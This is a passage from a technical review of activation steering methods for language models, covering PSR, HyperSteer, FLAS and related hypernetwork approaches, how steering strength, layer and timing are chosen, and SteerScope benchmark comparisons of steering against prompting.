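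These differences were very uneven. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic moved some tokens a long way and left others almost unchanged. If a prompt moves three tokens by 0, 8 and 1, a steering vector at strength 3 matches the average but moves every token by the wrong amount.

Their method, called PSR, therefore lets the strength depend on the activation:

h' = h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = ReLU(h · u + b)

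Training finds the direction z as well as u and b, which decide how strongly to steer each token. The main objective makes the edited activations match the prompted ones:

loss = average of (activation with the edit − activation with the prompt)²

The average covers all tokens and every layer after the edit. Including every layer discourages edits that look right at first but cause problems in later layers. An alternative objective maximizes the probability of the prompted answer, without comparing activations. With either objective, a judge can first remove answers in which the prompt failed, so the intervention is trained only on successes and can become more reliable than the prompt.

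In AxBench, the version that edits every layer scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. But on the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

The token-by-token strengths explain only part of this success. Ordinary vectors with a constant strength, which Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate the prompt at every layer, scored 0.783 and 1.053. With an edit at a single layer of the 9B model, the constant strength did about as well as the variable one (0.903 against 0.900). Variable strengths made a bigger difference for character traits. On Llama 3.1 8B, with answers as coherent as the prompted ones, they raised the average trait score of a single-layer edit from 50 to 75 out of 100. A difference in means scored 30, while prompting and PSR at every layer both scored 96.

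PSR did worse on formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections. On Gemma 2 9B, the prompt succeeded in 86% of cases and the best PSR version in 72%. Some of these instructions contain a number, and one vector for "include several sections" cannot distinguish two sections from three. For other instructions, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction per layer was too simple to copy them. Combining a single-layer PSR edit with the written instruction worked better than either alone, succeeding in 93% of cases.

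When the imitation works, it can be very close. From layer 10 onward, the all-layer version for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B produced activations closer to those of the original prompt than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. This closeness is also a drawback for translation, because the intervention reproduces any errors in how the model interpreted the prompt.

### HyperSteer

ReFT-r1, RePS and PSR all need new examples and a new training run for each description. Sun and colleagues avoid this with HyperSteer, the hypernetwork that takes a description s and a request x and returns a steering vector Δ. Its roughly 16,000 training descriptions came with 72 requests each, which makes more than a million examples. For every example, GPT-4o mini had written a target response that follows the description, and the loss is

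loss = −log p(target response | x, h + Δ(s, x))

The steered model is frozen, but the gradient passes through it to the hypernetwork, which learns to produce vectors that make the target responses likely.

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model without its last few layers. It reads the description one token at a time. In the best version, each layer also has cross-attention from the description's tokens to the steered model's residual stream as that model processes the request. After the last layer, a small network converts the activation at the description's final token into Δ, which is added to the steered model's layer 20 at every token.

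Sun and colleagues compared three versions that receive different information about the request. The first receives only the description, so it always produces the same vector for the same description. It scored 0.373 on held-out concepts with Gemma 2 2B. The second also receives the text of the request and scored 0.480. The third uses cross-attention to the steered model's representation of the request and scored 0.608. The order was the same on Gemma 2 9B, with scores of 0.633, 0.760 and 0.934. The steered model's representation of the request was evidently more useful than the request's text.

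They also trained the network on different numbers of descriptions, from ten to the full set. The held-out score rose by roughly the same amount each time they multiplied the number of descriptions by the same factor, so each further gain of that size requires adding more descriptions than the last.

HyperSteer takes less compute per description to train as the collection grows. A ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion operations to train. According to a curve that Sun and colleagues fitted to their runs, the compute HyperSteer needs to reach the same loss falls toward 88 trillion operations per description.

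Further experiments on Gemma 2 2B used only ten concepts and a shorter training run, so small differences between their scores mean little. Starting the hypernetwork from pretrained instead of random weights raised the score from 0.601 to 0.733 on seen descriptions and from 0.582 to 0.623 on held-out ones. Reducing it from 20 layers to 2 lowered the score slightly on seen descriptions (0.733 to 0.707) and more on held-out ones (0.623 to 0.549), so the extra depth seems to help mainly with interpreting unfamiliar descriptions. Sun and colleagues also tried training the version without access to the request to reproduce existing ReFT-r1 vectors, which worked about as well as training it on the output.

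For these results, GPT-4o mini both wrote the target responses and judged the outputs. When Sun and colleagues trained on Gemma's responses instead, the scores fell. They note that Gemma's responses may have been worse, or that GPT-4o mini may give higher scores to text in its own style.

### FLAS

HyperSteer still adds one vector to every token. FLAS, the method in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaces the vector with a velocity field v(h, t, c). Given an activation h, a time t and a description c, this function returns the direction and speed at which the activation should move. The software starts from the original activation h₀ and takes N steps:

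hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity field. The total time T sets the strength of the intervention. If v always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with strength T.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x for playfulness and y for informal wording, and that training has produced this velocity for "be playful":

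v = (3 − x, x − y)

It moves playfulness toward 3 and informality toward the current level of playfulness. (A real velocity field also depends on t.) With two steps, each step adds T/2 times the velocity:

| | Start | First velocity | After step 1 | Second velocity | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, T = 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Token B, T = 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
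| Token A, T = 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.25) |

Token A first moves mainly toward playfulness, then only toward informality, so its path bends. Token B is already playful enough, so only its informality changes. A single large step would take token A to (1, 0) + 2 × (2, 1) = (5, 2), well past the intended level of playfulness. With T = 1, token A moves less far, and the proportion of playfulness to informality in its movement is different.

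The network that computes v is about the size of one layer of the steered model. The steered model's first two layers process the description, and the network uses cross-attention to take in the result. It then combines information from earlier tokens, so the edit can depend on context. On Gemma 2 2B, the network has 98 million trainable parameters, while HyperSteer has 2.6 billion.

As with HyperSteer, training makes the target responses more likely. Each training step draws a random T between 0.5 and 2, so the velocity field has to work at many strengths. The loss has a second term, the diversity penalty:

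loss = −log p(target response | request, h after N steps) + 0.1 × D

D is the average cosine similarity between the velocities for different descriptions in the same batch, so it is high when the velocities all point the same way. Without a penalty on D, the network can settle early in training on one direction that helps a little with every description.

*Beyond Steering Vector* tests these choices by changing one at a time. These are the scores on held-out concepts with Gemma 2 2B:

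| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, with 3 steps | 1.015 |
| 1 step | 0.837 |
| 2 steps | 0.970 |
| 10 steps | 1.020 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 0.969 |
| Random starting weights | 0.968 |
| Steering at layer 10 instead of 20 | 1.044 |
| No access to the description | 0.109 |

Curved, multi-step paths, which the paper presents as essential to good steering, do help, but FLAS already scores well above HyperSteer's 0.608 with only one step. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something else, such as edits that differ between tokens, random strengths during training or the diversity penalty. The edits do vary between tokens. The average cosine similarity between the total edits at two tokens of the same text was 0.29, whereas a constant vector would give 1.

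The diversity penalty matters most at high strengths. At T = 4, twice the longest time used in training, the fluency score was about 0.2 out of 2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it. Even with the penalty, the text deteriorates at the highest strengths.

FLAS also slows generation, with each token taking about 1.5 times as long as without steering on Gemma 2 2B. HyperSteer adds almost no time per token because it computes its vector once, but processing the request before generation took 3.5 times as long.

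### Scores on seen and held-out descriptions

The table gives AxBench scores, out of 2, for steering at layer 20 of both models. "Seen" descriptions appeared in the training data, but the test requests were new.

| | 2B, seen | 2B, held-out | 9B, seen | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |
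| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

A network could earn a high seen score by memorizing a good vector for each training description. It cannot do this for held-out descriptions, which are new to it, just like a user's specification that nobody has tried before. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 have no held-out scores because they need examples for each description to produce a vector. An SAE feature needs no examples, but each description here is the label of the feature tested, so the distinction between seen and held-out does not apply.

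HyperSteer's held-out scores are impressive, even though they are lower than prompting's. Given only a description, it steered better than ReFT-r1 did after training on 144 examples per concept. The held-out concepts do not seem much easier than the seen ones, since prompting scored only slightly higher on them. HyperSteer's performance depends partly on having seen the description in training, since it loses 0.13 to 0.16 points when the description is new, whereas FLAS loses almost nothing on the small model.

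FLAS is the first of these networks to beat prompting on held-out descriptions. Its lead is large on Gemma 2 2B, but its lead of 0.022 on Gemma 2 9B is inconclusive, because scores on the 2B model varied by up to about 0.04 depending on which 100 held-out concepts were drawn from a pool of 500.

The scores in the table are also less directly comparable than they appear. AxBench never released its list of held-out concepts, so *Beyond Steering Vector* made its own split and took the scores for prompting and HyperSteer from earlier papers. FLAS could write up to 256 tokens per answer, compared with 128 in the original benchmark, which gave it more room to express the concept. On the other hand, FLAS used T = 2 for every description, while most of the other steering methods used the best strength for each one. It would be fairer to run all the methods on the same tests, as Yang and colleagues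 did with ReFT-r1, RePS, PSR, HyperSteer and FLAS. They found that none of the five expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

In one of the paper's own examples, FLAS scored higher than prompting with an answer containing numbers that look invented. The description was "numerical references or identifiers", and the user asked why stars are hard to see from a city. The prompted model explained light pollution without numbers and scored 0. FLAS scored 1.2 with an answer that mentions 181,000 artificial lights, $1,200 in damages and rural areas with 75 stars, although thousands of stars are visible from a dark place. The judge gave this answer full marks for relevance.

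### Other inputs and other models

The same idea works with other kinds of networks and specifications. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, train a network to generate activations that fit a description, using a technique from image generation called flow matching. In training, they mix a real activation a₁ with random noise a₀ to get aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁, and the network learns the velocity that leads from noise to the activation:

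loss = ‖v(aₜ, t, c) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

FLAS learns its velocities from the model's output, whereas UniSteer learns them from examples of activations. To steer, UniSteer moves an activation part of the way back toward noise, using a description of its current state, then forward again using the target description. Moving it further back gives a stronger edit.

UniSteer's 270,000 training examples come from several collections, including AxBench, personality traits, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and lists of formatting rules. A user can combine requirements in one description, such as "Be concise and harmless". Shi and colleagues tested UniSteer on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and it expressed personality traits more strongly than methods trained separately for each trait. However, the training examples for personality traits came from the same collection as the test,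 so this result does not show how UniSteer handles an unfamiliar trait.

*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni et al., 2026) applies a hypernetwork to image generators. The hypernetwork takes an embedding from CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in the same space, and outputs a multiplier and an offset for each number in the activations. The training loss compares activations from steered neutral prompts with activations from prompts that describe the concept. For each number, it sorts the values in both sets and averages the gaps between the sorted values, so the prompts do not need to be paired.

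After training on 618 visual concepts, such as painting styles, the network handled 158 held-out ones about as well as LinEAS, a method that has to train on each concept separately. With the image generator DMD2, the network took 0.26 seconds per concept, and LinEAS took 936. Human judges preferred HyperTransport's image to the prompted one in 30 of the 41 cases where both images matched the original prompt and the judges had a preference. But prompting more often produced an image that matched the original prompt. HyperTransport's clearest advantage was control over strength. With DMD2, the amount of a style in the image closely followed the strength setting (a rank correlation of 0.98), while asking for a percentage of the style in the prompt had little effect (0.27).

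A specification can be a person's answers to a survey about values instead of a description, as in *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026). One network summarizes the answers in 32 numbers, and a hypernetwork converts these into a steering vector for Llama 3 8B. The training loss rewards the steered model for giving the same answers as the person to other survey questions.

Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on 848 new respondents to the World Values Survey. It predicted their remaining answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the same model with all of their known answers in its prompt. On another survey, the two methods were about equal, and VISTA lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on questions where the person agreed with the majority. VISTA can also choose which questions to ask, and on the World Values Survey, about eight of 131 questions gave 94% of the benefit of a full set of answers.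 Xu and colleagues did not test whether steering toward a person's values weakens the model's safety training.

### Where the training descriptions come from

HyperSteer and FLAS were trained on the same 16,000 descriptions, all of which are labels of SAE features of Gemma 2. The held-out descriptions come from the same list. These labels mostly describe things that appear in a text rather than ways of writing. For example, two of HyperSteer's held-out descriptions are "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "occurrences of mathematical symbols or notation".

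A held-out label may also be nearly identical to a training label, because SAEs can contain near-duplicate features. If a random split puts one of these features in the training set and the other in the test set, the network has in effect already been trained on the answer. Maiorca and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their image concepts and found little or no tendency for held-out concepts to work better when they were close to a training concept, which supports their claim of real generalization. But their concepts did not come from SAE labels, so this result does not rule out the problem for HyperSteer or FLAS.

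The training is also narrow because GPT-4o mini tried to include the concept in every target response. Neither network trained on examples of reducing something, so "Do not flatter" is a different kind of task from anything in their training data. A network that has learned to insert whatever a description mentions might even produce more flattery, much as the vector built by Stolfo and colleagues made a forbidden word more likely.

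Changing the steered model does not remove the limitation. FLAS scored 0.960 on Qwen3 4B, which suggests that the method works beyond Gemma, but that test reused the Gemma labels. Sun and colleagues say that getting better descriptions, for example by collecting them from people, is a priority for future work. Methods that train on one description at a time are less affected because they can use any description that someone can produce examples for. Heyman and Vandeputte's results on traits and formatting rules are therefore better evidence about ordinary specifications than the AxBench scores are, but each of those specifications needed its own training run.

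## Setting the place, timing and strength of an intervention

A steering vector only gives a direction. Before it can change any text, a person or a program has to choose a layer, the tokens to steer, a strength and, if the change should not always apply, a condition for switching it on. The edit at the chosen layer then becomes

h' = h + gαv

where g is 1 at the tokens to steer and 0 at all others. A description like "be playful" contains almost no information about these choices, so automatic methods mostly make them by experiment.

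### What happens as the strength rises

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the behavior peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout the range, to nearly zero at the highest strengths. The peak came at different strengths for different behaviors, and a few, mostly formatting behaviors, kept improving with stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples remained usable at higher strengths.

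In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the concept score at earlier layers, but at later layers the score mostly kept rising. The instruct score fell with strength for every method. Larger models can lose quality too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Qwen3.6-27B uniformly toward honesty or compassion made its answers less coherent at higher strengths.

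Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain both ends of the curve. They start from a simplified model that has learned its training text perfectly, so any edit, in either direction, makes its predictions worse. For small strengths, the increase in prediction error is roughly

increase in error ≈ cα²

where c is a constant that depends on the vector and the text. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. The probability of the target concept grows in proportion to a small strength, so gentle steering costs little for what it achieves.

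At very high strength, the steering vector outweighs the prompt. A transformer repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard size. If the activation is h = (1, 2), the steering vector is v = (1, 0) and the strength is α = 100, the edited activation is (101, 2), which after rescaling is almost the same as v alone. The model then predicts the same next words whatever the user asked. Vectors for joy, for example, made words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" the most likely. Experiments on eleven language models broadly confirmed both results.

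In this theory, the concept's probability rises along an S-shaped curve and never falls, whereas the behavior in Bas and Novak's experiments rises and then falls. This is probably because the theory counts words that belong to the concept, while the judge in the experiments reads the whole answer. For example, a text that repeats "happiness" contains many joyful words but isn't a joyful answer.

### Why the behavior can change abruptly

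Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect steering with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behavior from examples in its prompt. In their account, both change how strongly the model "believes" that a certain behavior is called for. Steering shifts the starting belief, and each example adds evidence. If p is the probability of the behavior and N is the number of examples, then

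log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

The constant b is the model's initial inclination, a is the effect of one unit of strength, and γ is the weight of the examples. The exponent k is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

Strength adds to the log-odds on the left in equal steps, but equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. With b = −6, a = 2 and no examples:

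| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 hardly changes the behavior, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 38 percentage points to the behavior's probability. The threshold also depends on the prompt. If γ = 1 and k = 0.5, 16 examples add 4 to every log-odds value, and the probability at strength 1 rises from 1.8% to 50%.

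Bigelow and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements typical of a narcissist, a psychopath or one of three other personas. The prompt contained up to 128 example answers in character. They fitted the constants on some strengths and predicted the probabilities of the model's answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

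An automatic tool that tries only a few widely spaced strengths could therefore go from no effect to the full effect in one step. A strength that looks harmless on single requests could also cross the threshold in a long conversation that already contains examples of the behavior. But the test used one-word answers and averages over many prompts. The formula also holds only at moderate strengths, so it does not cover the decline in quality at high strengths.

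### Choosing a strength

This small, made-up example shows how AxBench selects intervention strengths, with two requests for tuning and separate ones for the test. Each cell lists the concept, instruct and fluency scores, then their harmonic mean.

| Strength | First tuning request | Second tuning request | Tuning average | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 2, 2 → 1.5 | 0, 2, 2 → 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
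| 20 | 2, 2, 1 → 1.5 | 1, 2, 2 → 1.5 | **1.50** | 1.20 |
| 30 | 2, 1, 1 → 1.2 | 2, 1, 2 → 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 40 | 2, 0, 1 → 0 | 2, 1, 1 → 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Strength 20 scores highest on the tuning requests, so the reported score is its score on the test requests, 1.20. A researcher who picked the strength on the test requests would choose 30 and report 1.35. That score is inflated because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be one that chance has raised. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, the scores for a single concept typically varied by about 0.43 from one request to the next, so an average over five requests is off by about 0.19. If all 14 strengths in AxBench had a true score of 0.5, the best measured average would be around 0.8.

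The order of averaging also affects the score. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues average each of the three scores across answers first and then take the harmonic mean, which gives 1.00 instead of 0.75 for strength 10 in the table. Their order never gives a lower result than AxBench's. This may be one reason their unfiltered SAE features scored higher than those in AxBench.

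Tuning separately for each description is fair as long as the test requests are not used for tuning. However, a method that needs strength 8 for one description and 40 for another can score well this way, even though a user would have to repeat the tuning for every new description. *Beyond Steering Vector* raises this objection, and FLAS avoids the problem by using a single path length. AxBench already adapts its strengths partly to each concept by multiplying them by the highest activation observed for that concept.

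The right strength also depends on the model and the prompt. To induce fear, *Right Token, Right Time* uses a strength of 30 in Gemma 2 2B and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that the best strength also varies between prompts.

Another approach is to set a minimum quality and then steer as strongly as it allows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first ruling out strengths at which the output collapses, then maximizing the concept within a limit on prediction error. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) sets a range of strengths for each personality trait. The range runs from the weakest strength with a statistically significant effect to the strength that expresses the trait most before perplexity rises by 50% or a coherence benchmark falls by 25%. Perplexity measures how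 unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it rises when the text becomes garbled.

The choice of limit can change which strength is selected. In the table above, requiring an average fluency of 1.5 and then maximizing the concept score would select strength 30, where the answers partly drift away from the requests. A fluency limit also can't detect fluent but false statements, like those in Goodfire's pirate example.

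### Choosing a layer

The simplest choice is a fixed layer near the middle. Bas and Novak always steered at layer 15 of 32, and *Right Token, Right Time* used layer 16 in both its models. Very early layers seem to be a poor choice. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), steering at layer 0 produced text with low fluency. But results do not vary smoothly with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, FLAS did worse at layer 15 (0.946) than at layer 10 or layer 20. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, so a fixed layer may be the wrong one for a particular behavior.

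A search avoids this risk but takes more computation. The program steers at each layer with several strengths, discards every combination whose answers fall below a minimum level of coherence, and keeps the one whose answers show the behavior most strongly. With 32 layers, 14 strengths and five requests, the program must generate 2,240 answers for each description. Limiting the search to a few middle layers makes it practical.

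Hoppe and colleagues avoid generating text at this stage. They collect short sentences that express a high or low level of a trait and measure how far each sentence's activation lies along the trait's vector. For each middle layer, they compute the Fisher ratio:

ratio = (high average − low average)² / (high variance + low variance)

Suppose the averages at one layer are 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, so the ratio is 9/2 = 4.5. At another layer, the averages are 10 and 2 but both variances are 16, so the ratio is 64/32 = 2. The method picks the first layer because its two groups overlap less, even though their averages are closer together.

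They tested this on Llama 3 8B by raising extraversion and neuroticism and lowering agreeableness at the same time. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Full method | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |

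Steering at random layers barely changed the traits but raised perplexity just as much. The last row shows a separate problem with combining descriptions, which is that a vector trained on normal activations works badly once another vector has changed them at an earlier layer. The full method therefore trains each vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted.

This is good evidence that the layer matters, but weaker evidence for choosing it by the Fisher ratio, because Hoppe and colleagues did not compare that rule with a fixed middle layer or a search. Their appendix describes a slightly different rule, choosing the layer where a classifier best separates the two groups. The answers were one-sentence self-descriptions on a personality questionnaire, which may not reflect how the model behaves in longer conversations.

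Good separation does not guarantee good steering, and AxBench's results show that this also applies when choosing a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, difference-in-means vectors recognized concepts almost equally well at layers 10 and 20 (0.948 and 0.946, where 1 is perfect), but their steering scores were 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, so separation would have given little basis for choosing the better layer.

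### Switching an intervention on and off

Some specifications apply only in certain situations. In Goodfire's service, the AutoConditional function generated conditions that determined when feature edits applied. Given "pirates", it chose a set number of relevant features and a threshold for their activity. A developer could also write a rule that stopped the answer if the pirate features became too active. Goodfire's documentation does not report how often such conditions switched on at the wrong time or failed to switch on.

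The condition can also come from the contrastive examples. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the strength when an activation already resembles the desired examples. It scores the activation's similarity to the desired examples and to the undesired ones, then multiplies the strength by the undesired score divided by the sum of both. If the desired score is 1 and the undesired score is 3, the edit keeps 75% of its strength. An unfamiliar prompt could get a high undesired score by accident, so a second factor weakens or switches off the edit for prompts unlike any of the examples.

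*Right Token, Right Time*, by Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, decides at every token whether to steer. It fixes the strength and limits steering to a certain share of the tokens. Its simpler rule, CFP, measures how far each activation already lies in the desired direction and steers the tokens that fall below a threshold. PSR instead learns a separate strength for each token.

Their other rule, CLABS, also considers the recent past. Let eₜ be how far token t falls short of a target level. CLABS keeps a running average of these shortfalls and uses it to set the probability of steering:

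ēₜ = 0.8ēₜ₋₁ + 0.2eₜ

probability of steering = p₀ + eₜ + 0.2ēₜ

The software limits the result to between 0 and 1 and adjusts p₀ to meet the budget. Suppose p₀ is 0 and the current shortfall is 0.5. If the recent average is also 0.5, the probability is 60%. If the recent text was mostly on target, with an average of −0.5, the probability is 40%. A lasting drift therefore gets more steering than a brief dip.

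The experiments made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B less toxic, more fearful or sadder. When few tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS changed the behavior two to three times as much as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved about 90% of the full effect by steering around half of the tokens. The table shows how much steering worsened Gemma's ordinary answers. The win rates are how often GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

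| Tokens steered | Perplexity (less toxic) | Win rate (less toxic) | Win rate (fearful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43% | 38% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 50% | 41% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57% | 47% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56% | 45% |

Choosing the tokens well clearly helps, but the memory in CLABS adds only a little. In a separate test that steered half of the tokens, steering randomly chosen tokens reduced toxicity by 0.12, CLABS without memory reduced it by 0.21, and full CLABS reduced it by 0.24. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.02.

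The comparison with steering every token is less conclusive because all the methods used the same strength. Steering every token more gently would also have preserved fluency, perhaps with a similar change in behavior, but the experiments did not test this. They also used only models without chat training and three targets that existing classifiers could score. For a specification like "do not flatter", the software would first need a reliable way to detect which tokens are moving toward flattery.

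## How reliable the interventions are, compared with prompting

Most reported scores come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few others. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, which evaluates 23 methods on the same 15 measures, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its concepts are SAE labels, as in AxBench, so the results apply more directly to topics than to instructions such as "answer concisely".

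### How SteerScope separates the concept from the side effects

The 23 methods include two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. In the main prompting baseline, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 writes an instruction for each of 500 concepts. A simpler baseline puts the concept into a fixed sentence that tells the model to mention it even where it makes no sense. DeepSeek-V3.2 also writes 72 pairs of answers per concept, one with the concept and one without, for the methods that need examples.

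SteerScope separates the three ratings that AxBench combines. Efficacy is the concept score alone. Relevance and fluency count as side effects, along with nine other measures: exam knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, formatting rules, common misconceptions, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each measure,

degradation = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the measure

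with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven degradations. Suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, exam accuracy falls from 56% to 53%, and nothing else changes. The degradations are 0.2 and 0.03, and the composite is 0.23 / 11, or about 0.02.

The composite averages eleven measures, so it can hide a serious problem in one of them. If an intervention made a model comply with every harmful request and changed nothing else, its composite would be at most 0.09. The composite is useful for comparing methods in general, but a safety team would have to look at each measure separately.

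### More of the concept, more side effects

No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the DeepSeek-written prompt without a higher composite side effect. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating intervention that edits every layer, was one of the strongest methods. At the intervention strength that worked best overall, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

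The choice between prompting and A-PSR still depends on how much of the concept someone needs, because A-PSR gives more of the concept but does more damage. The English part of SteerScope's language test, which uses 50 concepts, shows this tradeoff. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the overall score is AxBench's.

| | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: overall gain | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: overall gain |
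|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

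On the 2B model, A-PSR raises the concept score by 0.35 points more than the DeepSeek-written prompt does, but it also lowers relevance by 0.37 points more. On the 9B model, its concept advantage is about the same, and the extra loss of relevance is less than half as large. A-PSR also has the highest overall gain on both models, so a benchmark with only those three scores would rank it above prompting.

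The fixed-sentence prompt complicates the case for using steering to get strong effects. It made the 9B model express the concept slightly more than A-PSR did, although the responses lost much more relevance. A blunt enough instruction can evidently have a strong effect on a capable model. On the 2B model, the same sentence did worse than the DeepSeek-written prompt on every measure, so part of prompting's advantage there comes from having a much stronger model write the prompt.

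Yang and colleagues also checked whether their main result depends on weighting the eleven side effects equally, by recomputing the composite with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no method beat the DeepSeek-written prompt on both efficacy and side effects. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a method that beats prompting.

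### What training adds, and what weak steering can improve

Methods that learn their intervention generally offered a better trade-off than those that compute it from existing activations, such as difference in means. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training, unlike averaging, accounts for the effect on the output. As in AxBench, learning only to recognize the concept was not enough. A linear probe, which is trained this way, raised the overall score by 0.09 on the 2B model and 0.21 on the 9B model, less than difference in means did.

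Side effects usually grew with strength, but some weak interventions improved measures unrelated to the concept. On the 2B model, several raised accuracy on MMLU exam questions. When Yang and colleagues reversed the directions, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. If any small disturbance helped, both directions should have helped, so the vector's content must affect how the model answers exam questions. A low strength therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities unchanged.

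### Requests in other languages

A person who steers a model may not control the language that users write in. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method on English requests and kept it for translations of the requests into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They then calculated

retention = average overall gain in the four other languages / overall gain in English

where each gain is relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

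| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-written prompt | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fixed-sentence prompt | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| RePS | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 |

On the 2B model, most activation methods lost much more of their effect than prompting did. The gaps were smaller on the 9B model, where A-PSR retained about as much of its effect as the DeepSeek-written prompt. A-PSR also had higher overall gains than that prompt in the other languages, with 0.87 versus 0.85 on the 2B model and 1.13 versus 0.98 on the 9B model.

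The losses have different causes. On the 2B model, HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly in the other languages as in English, with a gain of 0.80 against 0.79, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45. Most methods followed this pattern. FLAS was the exception, as its concept gain on the 2B model fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Testing only for the concept would therefore reveal FLAS's problem but not HyperSteer's.

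Retention can also make a weak method look good. On the 9B model, the linear probe had the highest retention, 1.23, because its English gain was only 0.21. It still did far worse than HyperSteer in the other languages.

### Why FLAS beats prompting on AxBench and trails it here

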